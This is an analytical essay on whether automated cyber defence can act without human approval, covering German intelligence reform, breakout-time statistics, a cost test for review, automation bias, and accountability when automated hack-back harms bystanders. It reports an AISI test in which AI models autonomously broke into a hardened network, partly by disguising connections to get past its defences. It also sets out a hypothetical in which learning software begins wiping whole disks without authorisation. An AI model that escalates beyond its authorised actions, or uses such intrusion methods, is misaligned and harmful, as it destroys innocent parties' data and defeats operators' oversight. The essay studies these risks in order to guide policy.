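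Companies worry more immediately about the software flaws the BND needs to break into computers. The July draft required the BSI to pass previously unknown flaws to the BND, which might prefer using a flaw to having it fixed. If the supplier's ordering server had the same flaw, criminals could find it too. The digital industry association Bitkom insists that known flaws be closed for everyone without delay. It also wants companies to know in advance exactly what the services can demand of them. *Stellungnahme RefE Gesetz zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), from BDI, the main federation of German industry, also calls for tight limits on how the services handle flaws.

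Neither association opposes a stronger role for the intelligence services. Bitkom says in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) that eight in ten companies expect hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as hacking and sabotage, to cause a serious crisis in Germany. It thinks the reform could contribute significantly to the country's defence. It also welcomes the absence of any general duty to decrypt data or build back doors.

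### The government's reasons for involving the BND

The government answers the constitutional objections mainly by arguing that the existing division of labour leaves gaps. The BND has technical abilities that the police lack, and foreign services give it information on condition that the BND does not pass it on. If a foreign service told the BND which server was about to attack German hospitals, the BND might be the only German agency that could lawfully use the tip.

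Schantz replies that if stopping attacks is legally a police task, the government should give the police the necessary skills instead of giving the task to whoever already has them. The cybersecurity bill would partly do this by funding several hundred new police posts. Schantz also rejects the argument about foreign information, arguing that agreements between intelligence services should not override the way German law divides responsibility.

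The reply about skills is persuasive in the long run, but the BKA cannot recruit and train 264 people before the next serious attack. The problem with foreign information may last longer, because the police cannot make another country's service trust them. Both are reasons to let the BND act in certain cases, but not to leave the decision to an AI, since the BND's own officers have the skills and are allowed to see the information.

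## Does human approval make defence too slow?

The German interior ministry's case for acting without human review reportedly starts with speed, and some intruders do move faster than any analyst can respond. But many victims lose far more time before a response is ready to approve, because nobody notices the attack or knows who may act on it.

### How fast intruders move

The most quoted measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, puts the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the attackers began stealing data within four minutes.

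The hospital supplier's intruder logged in at 2:10. At the average speed, the intruder would have reached a second machine at 2:39, two minutes before the analyst pressed the button at 2:41. At the record speed, the intruder would have reached it before the analyst had opened the alert.

CrowdStrike sells software that responds to attacks automatically, so it has a commercial interest in the 29-minute average. The average leaves out every intruder whom defenders stopped on the first machine, because those intrusions have no breakout time. It also does not show how many attacks a person could have stopped. If a few slow intruders took many hours, most of the rest must have taken less than 29 minutes.

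*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's breach investigators, Mandiant, gives an even shorter time (Kutscher, 2026). When criminals broke in and then passed their access to a second group, the median time to the handover was 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, but the second group may not use it straight away, so this is not a breakout time. Mandiant still advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because they can be the start of something much worse.

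Mandiant also found that intruders had been inside networks for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. A victim that takes two weeks to notice an intruder loses little by waiting another twenty minutes for approval. Mandiant's cases probably overrepresent serious breaches, since organisations that stop an attack at once seldom need outside investigators.

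How soon attackers exploit a newly published software flaw matters more for approving patches than for containing intruders. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% the year before. They exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, a similar number to earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months.

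Mandiant's figure sounds far more alarming. It estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before a patch was available, compared with 63 days after the patch in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The two companies' results can both be right because they studied different flaws. A few flaws exploited long before they were published can also pull an average below zero without changing a median much.

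Neither result shows that human approval is the main cause of delay. There is nothing to approve until a patch exists, and defenders can then usually take a day to test it, though waiting is riskier for the flaws that attackers exploit first. Garrity notes that CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. That is tight for a large organisation but still leaves time for a person to try the patch on a spare machine.

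### Attacks that AI carries out alone

These figures mostly describe attacks by people. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what AI can do on its own. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Each AI model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the computers in the research department.

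Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The even older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended network.

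Five hours is plenty of time for a person to approve a response, but Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection on its computers and no security team, human or AI. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. A badly configured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services sooner than intended. The results therefore show that an AI can break into a fairly well-protected network by itself when automatic protection is the only defence, but they do not show whether an alert analyst would have stopped it.

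In June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, jointly warned that they expected AI to transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). They gave no data to support this forecast. They urged organisations to prepare for "fast containment and recovery" and to use AI in their defences, but did not call for removing human approval. Most of their practical advice concerned work that staff do before an attack, such as installing patches sooner and replacing old systems.

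Part of the forecast soon came true. In November, Britain's NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The agents search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run. But good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything the NCSC has seen" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agents exploited known kinds of weakness and made enough noise on a network to be easy to detect.

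This is good evidence that organisations can avoid many emergencies in which approval would be too slow, but it is weaker evidence about the attacks that remain. The NCSC can count only attacks that somebody noticed, so it will tend to miss stealthy ones, and it warns that future tools may be stealthier. Many organisations will also continue to neglect good practice, and they still need a way to respond to attacks.

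### Two security teams in the same test

A CISA test published in August 2026 gives a better idea of where defenders lose time. Two American organisations volunteered, and the agency's specialists attacked both at the same time with nearly the same methods. One provided government services and the other ran a water utility.

Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water utility's staff noticed the intruders almost at once and isolated the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. All three times are shorter than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, though a very fast intruder would have broken out sooner.

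The government organisation never responded to the attack. Its software raised alerts, but they were lost among thousands of false positives, some of which had higher severity ratings. The attackers eventually read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) adds that the organisation's staff were unsure who had the authority to act, while the utility had given its defenders the power to act quickly.

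The difference between the two teams was therefore much greater than the few minutes a person needs to approve an isolation. The government organisation could have saved most of that time by sorting its alerts better and telling analysts in advance what they were allowed to do. Two organisations are too few to show how common either problem is, and CISA's specialists were not trying to match the fastest criminals.

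Quick containment also protected the utility less than the response times suggest. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that, after losing the three workstations, the attackers continued from a computer that the utility's staff had given them to simulate an undetected intruder. They found a password stored in plain text and took over the whole Windows network. The defenders caught them again only at the entrance to the systems that control the water supply. Software that isolated workstations in two seconds would not have removed the password.

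### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring software can produce a flood of false alerts, as it did at the government organisation, without being unusually bad. Suppose a company's software examines a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The software then raises 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of the 999,900 harmless events). A system that acted automatically on every alert would therefore be wrong about 91% of the time.

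Better detection would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real, which would still be about 9% if the software caught every malicious event. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about half. The false positive rate is therefore the most important number for anyone thinking of automating a response, but vendors who advertise a 99% detection rate leave it out.

If each alert took ten minutes to review, 1,099 alerts a day would take 183 hours, or the full shifts of 23 analysts. A company with three analysts would have to ignore most alerts, spend about a minute on each, or let software sort them first.

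A larger share of alerts would be real if attacks became more common. With 1,000 malicious events a day instead of 100, the share would be about half. Noisy AI agents could cause such an increase, which would strengthen the case for automatic action even if each attack were no faster than before. However, many of those alerts would belong to the same intrusion, so an analyst could deal with them together.

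### A test for acting without approval

A 9% chance of being right is enough to justify some actions and far too low for others. Four quantities decide which:

- *p* is the chance that the alert is real;
- *D* is the extra harm an attacker does while the defender waits for approval;
- *F* is the harm done by taking the action when there is no attack;
- *h* is the share of false alarms that a human reviewer catches.

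Assume for now that reviewers never dismiss a real attack, and that an immediate response prevents the harm completely. If the software acts by itself, it does harm only when the alert is false, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose the software waits for a reviewer. If the alert is real, which has probability *p*, the delay causes harm *D*. If it is false, the reviewer prevents the mistake in a share *h* of cases and approves it in the rest, causing harm *F*. The expected harm is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × *F*.

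Acting automatically is better when the first total is smaller than the second. The mistakes that the reviewer would have approved anyway appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves a short condition:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *F*

The left side is the average cost of waiting, and the right side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The table applies the test to two actions. The amounts are illustrative, and expressing a hospital's losses in pounds is crude when some of them are injuries.

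| | Isolate one laptop | Shut down a hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the alert is real (*p*) | 9% | 9% |
| Harm from waiting (*D*) | £20,000 | £1 million |
| Harm of a wrong action (*F*) | £100 | £5 million |
| False alarms the reviewer catches (*h*) | 90% | 90% |
| Average cost of waiting | £1,800 | £90,000 |
| Average harm the reviewer prevents | £82 | £4.1 million |
| Better choice | act automatically | wait for approval |

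The laptop is an easy case because even a perfect reviewer would not be worth waiting for, and automatic isolation would make sense even if only one alert in 220 were real. The software would still disconnect ten innocent employees for every intruder it stopped. A company might find this hard to keep up, partly because employees who lose their connection every week start looking for ways around the security software, an effect the £100 does not include.

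For the hospital network, approval is better by a wide margin, but automatic shutdown would be better if several independent signs of an attack raised *p* above about 82%. A faster or more destructive attack would also strengthen the case for automatic shutdown. Ransomware groups increasingly destroy backups as well as encrypting files, according to Kutscher, which makes each minute of delay more expensive. If waiting cost £10 million instead of £1 million, *p* would only need to exceed about 31%.

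So a severe action does not always need a person's approval. But the people who set the rule must be able to trust the software's estimate of *p*, and a program that reports 95% certainty may be right much less often, especially about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### What the German argument assumes

The German ministry reportedly claims that human review adds no relevant quality assurance, which amounts to setting *h* near zero. If *h* is zero, the reviewer approves every mistake and only delays the action. The right side of the condition is then zero, so acting automatically is better however much harm a mistake would do.

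For severe actions, this conclusion holds only if *h* is extremely low. In the hospital example, waiting is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about 2% of false alarms. Review by a tired analyst who approves nine out of ten false alarms would still be worth the delay. The ministry would therefore need to show that reviewers catch almost no false alarms, not just that they often make mistakes.

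The test also compares only two options, acting with approval and acting without it, and omits the option of not acting. If neither software nor people can tell a real attack from a false alarm, that may be a reason to leave a foreign server alone until there is better evidence.

Human reviewers can dismiss a real attack, as CISA's test shows, so assuming that they never do makes human review look better than it is. Analysts at the government organisation investigated an alert about one server, could not find out who owned the machine or what it did, and closed the alert as a false positive, according to IntelFusions.

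Let *m* be the share of real attacks that reviewers dismiss, and *M* the harm from an attack they dismiss. The average cost of reviewing a real alert rises from *D* to (1 − *m*) × *D* + *m* × *M*, which replaces *D* in the test. Suppose a missed attack would cost the hospital £50 million and the alert is as likely to be real as false. Waiting for review would then be worthwhile only if the reviewer dismissed less than about 7% of real attacks.

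The two error rates are connected. An analyst who closes every alert correctly dismisses every false alarm, so *h* is 100%, but misses every attack. With the proportions in the base-rate example, that analyst would be right 91% of the time. A security team that judges its analysts by overall accuracy could therefore reward this analyst over colleagues who do catch attacks.

### How well people review alerts

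Psychologists have measured this kind of mistake in other settings. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds of its users followed the recommendation anyway.

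This is serious evidence of automation bias, but it does not support setting *h* near zero. The students rejected about a third of the wrong recommendations. If a hospital's reviewer did no better, waiting would still prevent an average of about £1.5 million of harm in the example, at a cost of £90,000. The comparison is loose, because students in a short laboratory task differ from analysts who know their network, have been on shift for nine hours and face far more false alarms.

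A human reviewer's main contribution may be knowledge of the network. Security analysts studied by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic in 2022 attributed most of their false positives to legitimate activity that matched the alert's rule. For example, an administrator scanning the network for faults looks much like an intruder scanning it for a way in. A colleague who knows about the maintenance can dismiss the alert in seconds. Software could do the same if it had access to the maintenance schedule, so this human advantage will shrink wherever organisations write down what their staff know.

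At CISA's government organisation, the analysts lacked that knowledge. Several security teams used different products and could not see one another's screens, so a human reviewer had little to add to the software's assessment. The German ministry's claim might have been nearly true there. Keeping the reviewers and giving them a list of servers and their owners would have improved matters.

Requiring human approval for every action can also make the review of major ones worse, because minor requests take up analysts' time. If isolating a laptop is automated, an analyst who would have had to approve a thousand isolations has time to investigate the one request to shut down a network.

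An organisation can measure how accurately its analysts review events. It can add harmless events and simulated attacks to their queue, without telling them which they are, and count how many of each they classify correctly. If it tests both the day and night shifts, it will learn whether the night shift needs different rules.

### What tests of automatic defence have measured

Automatic defence software needs the same scrutiny. AISI's test partly tested such software, because the network's computers ran protection software throughout. That software and the network's other safeguards withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed in all 23 completed runs against the two newer models. A defence that works well against today's attackers may become inadequate when a single new model is released.

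AI has done better at repairing software. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems examined open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found some flaws that the organisers had not planted.

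These systems worked on copies of programs, where they could test a patch before anyone relied on it. Software used to contain an intruder acts on live systems, so it cannot test its actions first in this way, which was Chismon's worry (Martin). The competition is therefore much stronger evidence about whether AI can find and repair flaws than about whether it can safely disconnect an ordering server.

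A useful test of containment must measure the harm to ordinary work. Zero Energy had no real users, according to Zorz, so an AI defender could have earned a perfect score by disconnecting every machine. A test for the hospital supplier would need dummy orders from forty hospitals, and would measure how many still got through while the software responded to the intrusion.

### Attackers who trigger the defence

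The test treats *p* as a fixed number, but an attacker can influence it. An intruder who knows what triggers an automatic response can trigger it deliberately and let the defender do the damage. For example, an attacker can enter wrong passwords to lock out staff, or forge the source address of hostile traffic so that it seems to come from a legitimate machine. A program that blocks the apparent source would then cut off a bank, a supplier or the company's own mail server.

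The models in AISI's test used the faulty router to make their connections look internal and get past the defences. The same method could make another machine look like the source of an attack. The attacker would choose the most damaging moment and target, so *F* would be larger than the average the company assumed when it wrote the rule.

As one protection, the supplier could limit how many machines the software can isolate without a person's approval, for example to five an hour. An attacker could then cause only a small disruption by triggering isolations, but in a real attack on fifty machines, the response would also have to wait for a person after the first five. The supplier could instead exempt its most important machines from automatic isolation, but an intruder who learned of the exemption would target those machines.

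An attacker can use the same tactic on people by flooding the security team with false alarms to hide a real one. At the government organisation, ordinary business activity was enough to cause such a flood. Requiring human approval prevents the attacker from turning the defender's own software against it, but gives the attacker a reason to exhaust the reviewers.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

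Automation can also do great damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update meant to help its security software recognise certain attacks. The update crashed Windows computers around the world, affecting about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive a correction. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file, which took days in large organisations.

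The update shows a weakness in the test, which is applied to one alert at a time. A thousand independent mistakes on different days are a nuisance, but one faulty rule that makes the same mistake on a thousand machines at once can stop a hospital, because the spare machines fail together with the ones they are supposed to replace. The update was not a response to an attack, so it does not show how often automatic containment goes wrong.

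More human approval would have been a poor remedy. An official at each hospital who had to approve every update would have seen a routine file from a trusted supplier and let it through. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the fault, and the company had sent the file to everyone at once. It later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over their timing. If it had begun with a few thousand machines, the crashes would have revealed the fault before it reached millions. The same precaution suits automatic containment, where staff can try a new rule on twenty laptops for a week before applying it to the whole company.

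### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

A defender can also have both speed and review by letting software isolate a machine at once and having a person then decide whether to keep it isolated. This is close to the Australian advice that autonomous actions should be preapproved and reversible, and to the Estonian proposal for court review after minor containment.

The same test applies with one change. If the reviewer catches a false alarm, the wrong action does harm only until somebody undoes it. Call that smaller harm *f*. Acting first is better than waiting when:

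*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *f*

This makes little difference for the laptop, because automatic isolation was already the better choice, but it could change the answer for the hospital network. Suppose that losing the network for twenty minutes would cost £100,000, compared with £5 million for a full day. Acting first would then cost about £82,000 on average, slightly less than the £90,000 cost of waiting. But if those twenty minutes cost £110,000, waiting would be slightly better. Nobody can estimate the harm that precisely, so a sensible hospital would look for a smaller step, such as cutting the link between two departments.

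The result depends on what happens during the twenty minutes. If a surgeon loses access to a patient's scans in the middle of an operation, *f* may be almost as large as *F*. At the hospital supplier, no lorries leave at twenty to three on a Saturday morning, so isolating the ordering server for a quarter of an hour would do the hospitals almost no harm. Isolating it for as long on a Monday might delay the day's deliveries.

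Someone must also be available to do the review. If the supplier has no analyst on duty until Monday, an isolation meant to last fifteen minutes lasts all weekend, and the dialysis wards run short. Waiting for approval would be no better, since the intruder would also have the whole weekend. The supplier could have the software isolate the server for fifteen minutes and ring a manager at home. If the manager did not answer, the software would follow a choice the company had made beforehand, perhaps reconnecting the server but allowing only orders from known hospitals.

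The reviewer may also be less willing to overrule the software once it has acted. Reconnecting a machine that turns out to be infected looks like the reviewer's mistake, while leaving a healthy one disconnected looks like caution. This reluctance would lower *h* and leave innocent users cut off for longer. A company can counter it by making the isolation expire unless a person renews it, though an intruder who knows about the time limit may wait for it to pass.

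When an action cannot be undone, such as wiping a rented server abroad, reviewing it afterwards cannot reduce the harm from a mistake. It is therefore usually better to wait for human approval, even during an attack. If the server is encrypting a hospital's files, for example, the hospital can usually disconnect from it while an official decides whether to wipe it.

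## Who answers for an automatic response that goes wrong

Suppose a government's cyber agency runs software that breaks into servers used to attack the country's hospitals and deletes the attacker's data, without waiting for an official to decide. On the night of the intrusion at the hospital supplier, the software traces the intruder's commands to a server abroad and wipes its disk. The server belongs to a veterinary laboratory, which did not know the intruder was using it. The laboratory has no backup and loses eleven weeks of test results.

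Nobody intended the deletion to go wrong, but several people made the error possible. In January, a minister authorised the agency to delete data on servers belonging to a named criminal group. An official then set the software to act whenever it estimated at least a 90% chance that a server belonged to the group. The supplier had designed the software to learn from experience, and after several operations in which malware came back from hidden copies, the software began to wipe whole disks instead of single files. At 3:20 in the morning, the operator on duty saw an internet address, a figure of 93% and a button that could stop the deletion within 30 seconds, but did not press the button.

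### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for the harm if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.

A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. The wiped disk is a similar case because the supplier did not program the software to wipe whole disks, the official did not ask for it and the minister had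 never heard of it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers. Blaming its programmers would be unfair if they had warned the buyer that it could choose the wrong targets. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less its commander controls what it does. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Because he holds that someone must answer for deaths in war, he also concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

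This conclusion does not carry over directly, because the laboratory's owners lost data rather than their lives. Sparrow also accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be like long-range artillery, where shells sometimes land in the wrong place and the officer who orders the firing takes that risk. Software that blocks a fixed list of addresses is more like artillery, while an AI agent that hunts for servers is closer to the aircraft.

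### Why the people who deploy the software may still be responsible

The 90% threshold weakens the official's claim not to have foreseen the mistake. If the software's estimates are accurate and it attacks fifty servers a year, on average up to five of them will belong to innocent owners. The official could have known that there would be victims, even without knowing that the laboratory would be one of them. The official accepted a predictable number of mistakes in return for speed, and can be asked to defend that decision.

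Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that a military chain of command already divides responsibility among its members. On this approach, the minister would answer for allowing deletion without approval and the official for the threshold. Whoever was supposed to monitor the software would answer for not noticing that it had begun to wipe whole disks. The supplier would share the blame if it had hidden the risk or tested the software carelessly, but would bear much less if it had clearly warned the agency.

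Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility beforehand for what the machine does. A minister who had to promise this publicly might insist on tighter limits. But the promise would give the minister no more control over the software, so it only partly addresses Sparrow's worry about blaming people unfairly.

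Some of this disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Matthias mentions two meanings: that a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, and that others may rightly resent or praise them. Even if none of the agency's staff deserves the laboratory's resentment, they can owe it an explanation, and the government can owe it money.

### What an approval button would change

After the incident, the agency might require the operator to press "approve" before each deletion. On Matthias's account, this would close the responsibility gap only if the operator knew enough to refuse. Matthias doubts that expert checking is practical, because nobody would need the machines if an expert were available to control every machine. That is too pessimistic here, because software could still do the slow work of tracing an attack, and an official would have to check only about fifty deletions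 a year.

Sparrow expects human approval to avoid the problem of responsibility for some time, until combat becomes too fast for it, but also points out that a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe has not made the whole decision. An operator who sees only "93%" is in much the same position. If the people who deploy the software are responsible anyway, the operator's approval matters less, because the minister and the official made the most important choices months earlier.

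*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to think that nominal human approval could be worse than none. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room's design had made those mistakes likely, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

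Elish also describes how regulators certify autopilots. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failure after that looks like the pilot's fault. The operator's 30 seconds could shift blame in the same way, even though that is enough time to press a button but not to find out who owns a foreign server.

Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and concerns public blame more than legal liability. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the machine, partly because months of inquiries had already traced the fault to it. A careful inquiry into the wiped disk could protect the operator in the same way, provided it was not run by the people who set the threshold.

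A fair rule would hold operators responsible only for ignoring something they could have noticed and acted on. If the screen had shown that the disk contained veterinary records, for example, the operator would have had good reason to press the button.

### Why the state answers under international law

International law does not require the laboratory's government to identify the guilty official. The main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law, and the International Court of Justice has relied on earlier drafts.

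Under the articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include its ministries and agencies. The articles do not mention software, but the agency chose to run the program, so the deletion is the agency's conduct, just as it would be if an employee had typed the command. The state is also responsible when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so it would not help the government to prove that the minister had never authorised wiping whole disks. The government could not use its own domestic law as an excuse either.

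A government probably could not excuse itself by saying that nobody could have foreseen what its software would learn. Under the articles, a state has an excuse when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, but not if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that gives learning software the power to delete data abroad has probably accepted the risk that the software will delete the wrong data.

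A private company's action counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The United States would therefore normally answer for companies carrying out approved operations under its August 2026 programme. If a company hacked back on its own initiative, its government would not usually be responsible unless the government later adopted the operation as its own.

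The laboratory's government must still show that the deletion broke an international obligation, which is less certain than who carried it out. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a guide to how existing international law applies to cyber operations, written by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. They agreed that an operation violates another state's sovereignty if it causes physical damage there or stops equipment from working, but they could not agree about operations that only delete data. The laboratory's government would therefore have a stronger claim if its machines stopped working than if it lost only the test results.

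### Countermeasures and what software can assess

If the deletion breached international law, the government might defend it as a countermeasure against another state's unlawful act. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, divides the conditions for a lawful countermeasure into substantive ones, such as proportionality, and procedural ones, such as notice. The table shows how far software could help with the main conditions.

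| Condition | What the UN articles require | What software could do | What would need human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | another state is responsible for a wrongful act | trace connections and compare malware with past attacks | whether a government directed the attackers |
| Notice | ask the state to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, with an exception to the last two for urgent measures | measure how fast an attack is spreading and send a prepared message | whether the danger justifies acting without warning |
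| Proportionality | the response is commensurate with the injury, considering the gravity of the act and the rights involved | count affected machines | how to weigh danger to patients against harm to others |
| Reversibility | as far as possible, the state can resume its obligations afterwards | prefer disconnection to deletion and make a copy first | whether a reversible measure would be good enough |

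Some of these conditions would be difficult to program even with perfect data, because governments disagree about them. Chatham House notes that the United States found the conditions beyond necessity and proportionality "far from clear". Austria says in a statement on the website of CCDCOE, the centre behind the Tallinn Manual, that the duty to notify may not apply to urgent countermeasures. Whoever writes the software's rules would have to choose one version of the law, which other governments might not accept.

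The example does not meet the requirement of attribution. If the criminals were working for themselves, they committed a crime, but no state necessarily committed a wrongful act. The government could take countermeasures against the laboratory's country only if that country had itself broken an obligation, for example by knowingly letting criminals use its territory.

Even if a hostile government had directed the attack, a countermeasure would excuse only a breach of obligations towards that government. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission explains that a third state keeps its claim if the countermeasure breaks an obligation owed to it. The laboratory's country would be such a third state. The commission distinguishes this from indirect losses, such as a foreign company's lost business when one government suspends a trade agreement with another.

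One possible rule would forbid software from deleting data in any country other than the one responsible for the attack. Software could apply this rule quite well. It would sometimes get a server's location wrong, but it could stop and ask a person whenever the location was uncertain.

The government could not escape responsibility by citing the 93% estimate either. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it is wrong about the original breach. Another national statement on the CCDCOE site sounds more lenient, since it requires a state to have reasonable grounds for its attribution, not the detailed evidence a court would need. That may be a sensible standard for deciding whether to act, but it does not settle who is responsible for an honest mistake.

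The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reports a concern that careful attribution could cause a legal problem, because by the time investigators are certain, the response may no longer be closely enough connected to the attack. This concern would favour automatic action, but the UN articles give it limited support. They allow countermeasures after an attack has ended if the responsible state refuses to make reparation, so a government does not lose every option by taking a week to identify the attacker.

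The commission also warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which countermeasures must not be, though it accepts that a state cannot always reverse every effect of a countermeasure. If disconnecting the server would have protected the hospitals, the agency would find it very hard to justify wiping the disk.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity fits the example better, because a state can invoke it even when the country it harms has done nothing wrong. Schaller (2017) noted in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that necessity had received much less attention than the other two legal grounds. The Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that necessity could justify some cyber operations against a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest.

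Software might detect the danger, for example from several hospitals' systems failing at once, but as with Japan's operations, it could hardly establish that there was no alternative. It would also have to determine whether the deletion would seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. For most veterinary laboratories it would not, but this one might be testing for an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

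A government cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Even if the plea succeeds, it does not settle whether the government should compensate the laboratory for its material loss. There is a good argument that it should, because the hospitals' country benefited from the operation that caused the loss.

A state without a valid excuse must make full reparation. It would have to restore the data if it could, pay for any remaining financial loss, including proven lost profits, and perhaps apologise. It might owe less compensation if the laboratory had carelessly left its server unprotected. But the claim under the articles belongs to the laboratory's government, which may not want a dispute with an ally over the loss of eleven weeks of test results.

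### What the laboratory could do itself

The laboratory would have to find out what had happened before it could bring its own claim in the responsible country's courts. It would know only that the data on a disk had disappeared between Friday and Saturday, and it would probably blame the criminals.

Herpig makes a similar point about the German cybersecurity bill. He writes that when the police act without telling the people affected, it is "structurally impossible" for those people to take legal action later. He wants an independent body, such as the federal data protection commissioner, to check secret operations, and regular figures on how many the authorities order, approve and carry out. With those figures, parliament could see if deletions had risen from fifty a year to five hundred, although the laboratory would still not know who had wiped its disk.

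An inspector would need records to reconstruct the night. The agency should log what the software found, how it reached 93%, what the operator saw and who had last changed the threshold. Because the software changes as it learns, the agency should also keep a copy of the version running that night. Someone outside the unit that ran the operation should hold these records, so that the unit cannot alter them.

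Herpig also warns that powers to delete or change data require clear standards for preserving evidence. Wiping the disk may have destroyed the proof that the intruder had used the server, as well as the laboratory's results. Copying the disk first would have preserved both, but also given a foreign government the laboratory's confidential files. The agency could reduce that risk by encrypting the copy and giving the key to a court or an inspector.

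Legal immunity, such as Canada gives people who follow an authorisation, may prevent the laboratory from suing the people involved. This is fair to the operator, who should not lose a house over a decision made in 30 seconds, but much less fair to the laboratory if the state does not pay instead. German police law already compensates uninvolved people in some cases when a lawful police measure harms them. A government could apply the same principle to cyber operations and pay innocent owners without requiring them to prove fault.

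The laboratory would also find it hard to claim against the supplier. The two have no contract, and the supplier's contract with the agency probably limits what the supplier must pay. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover destroyed data. But they would not help the laboratory, because they allow only individuals to claim and exclude data used for professional purposes.

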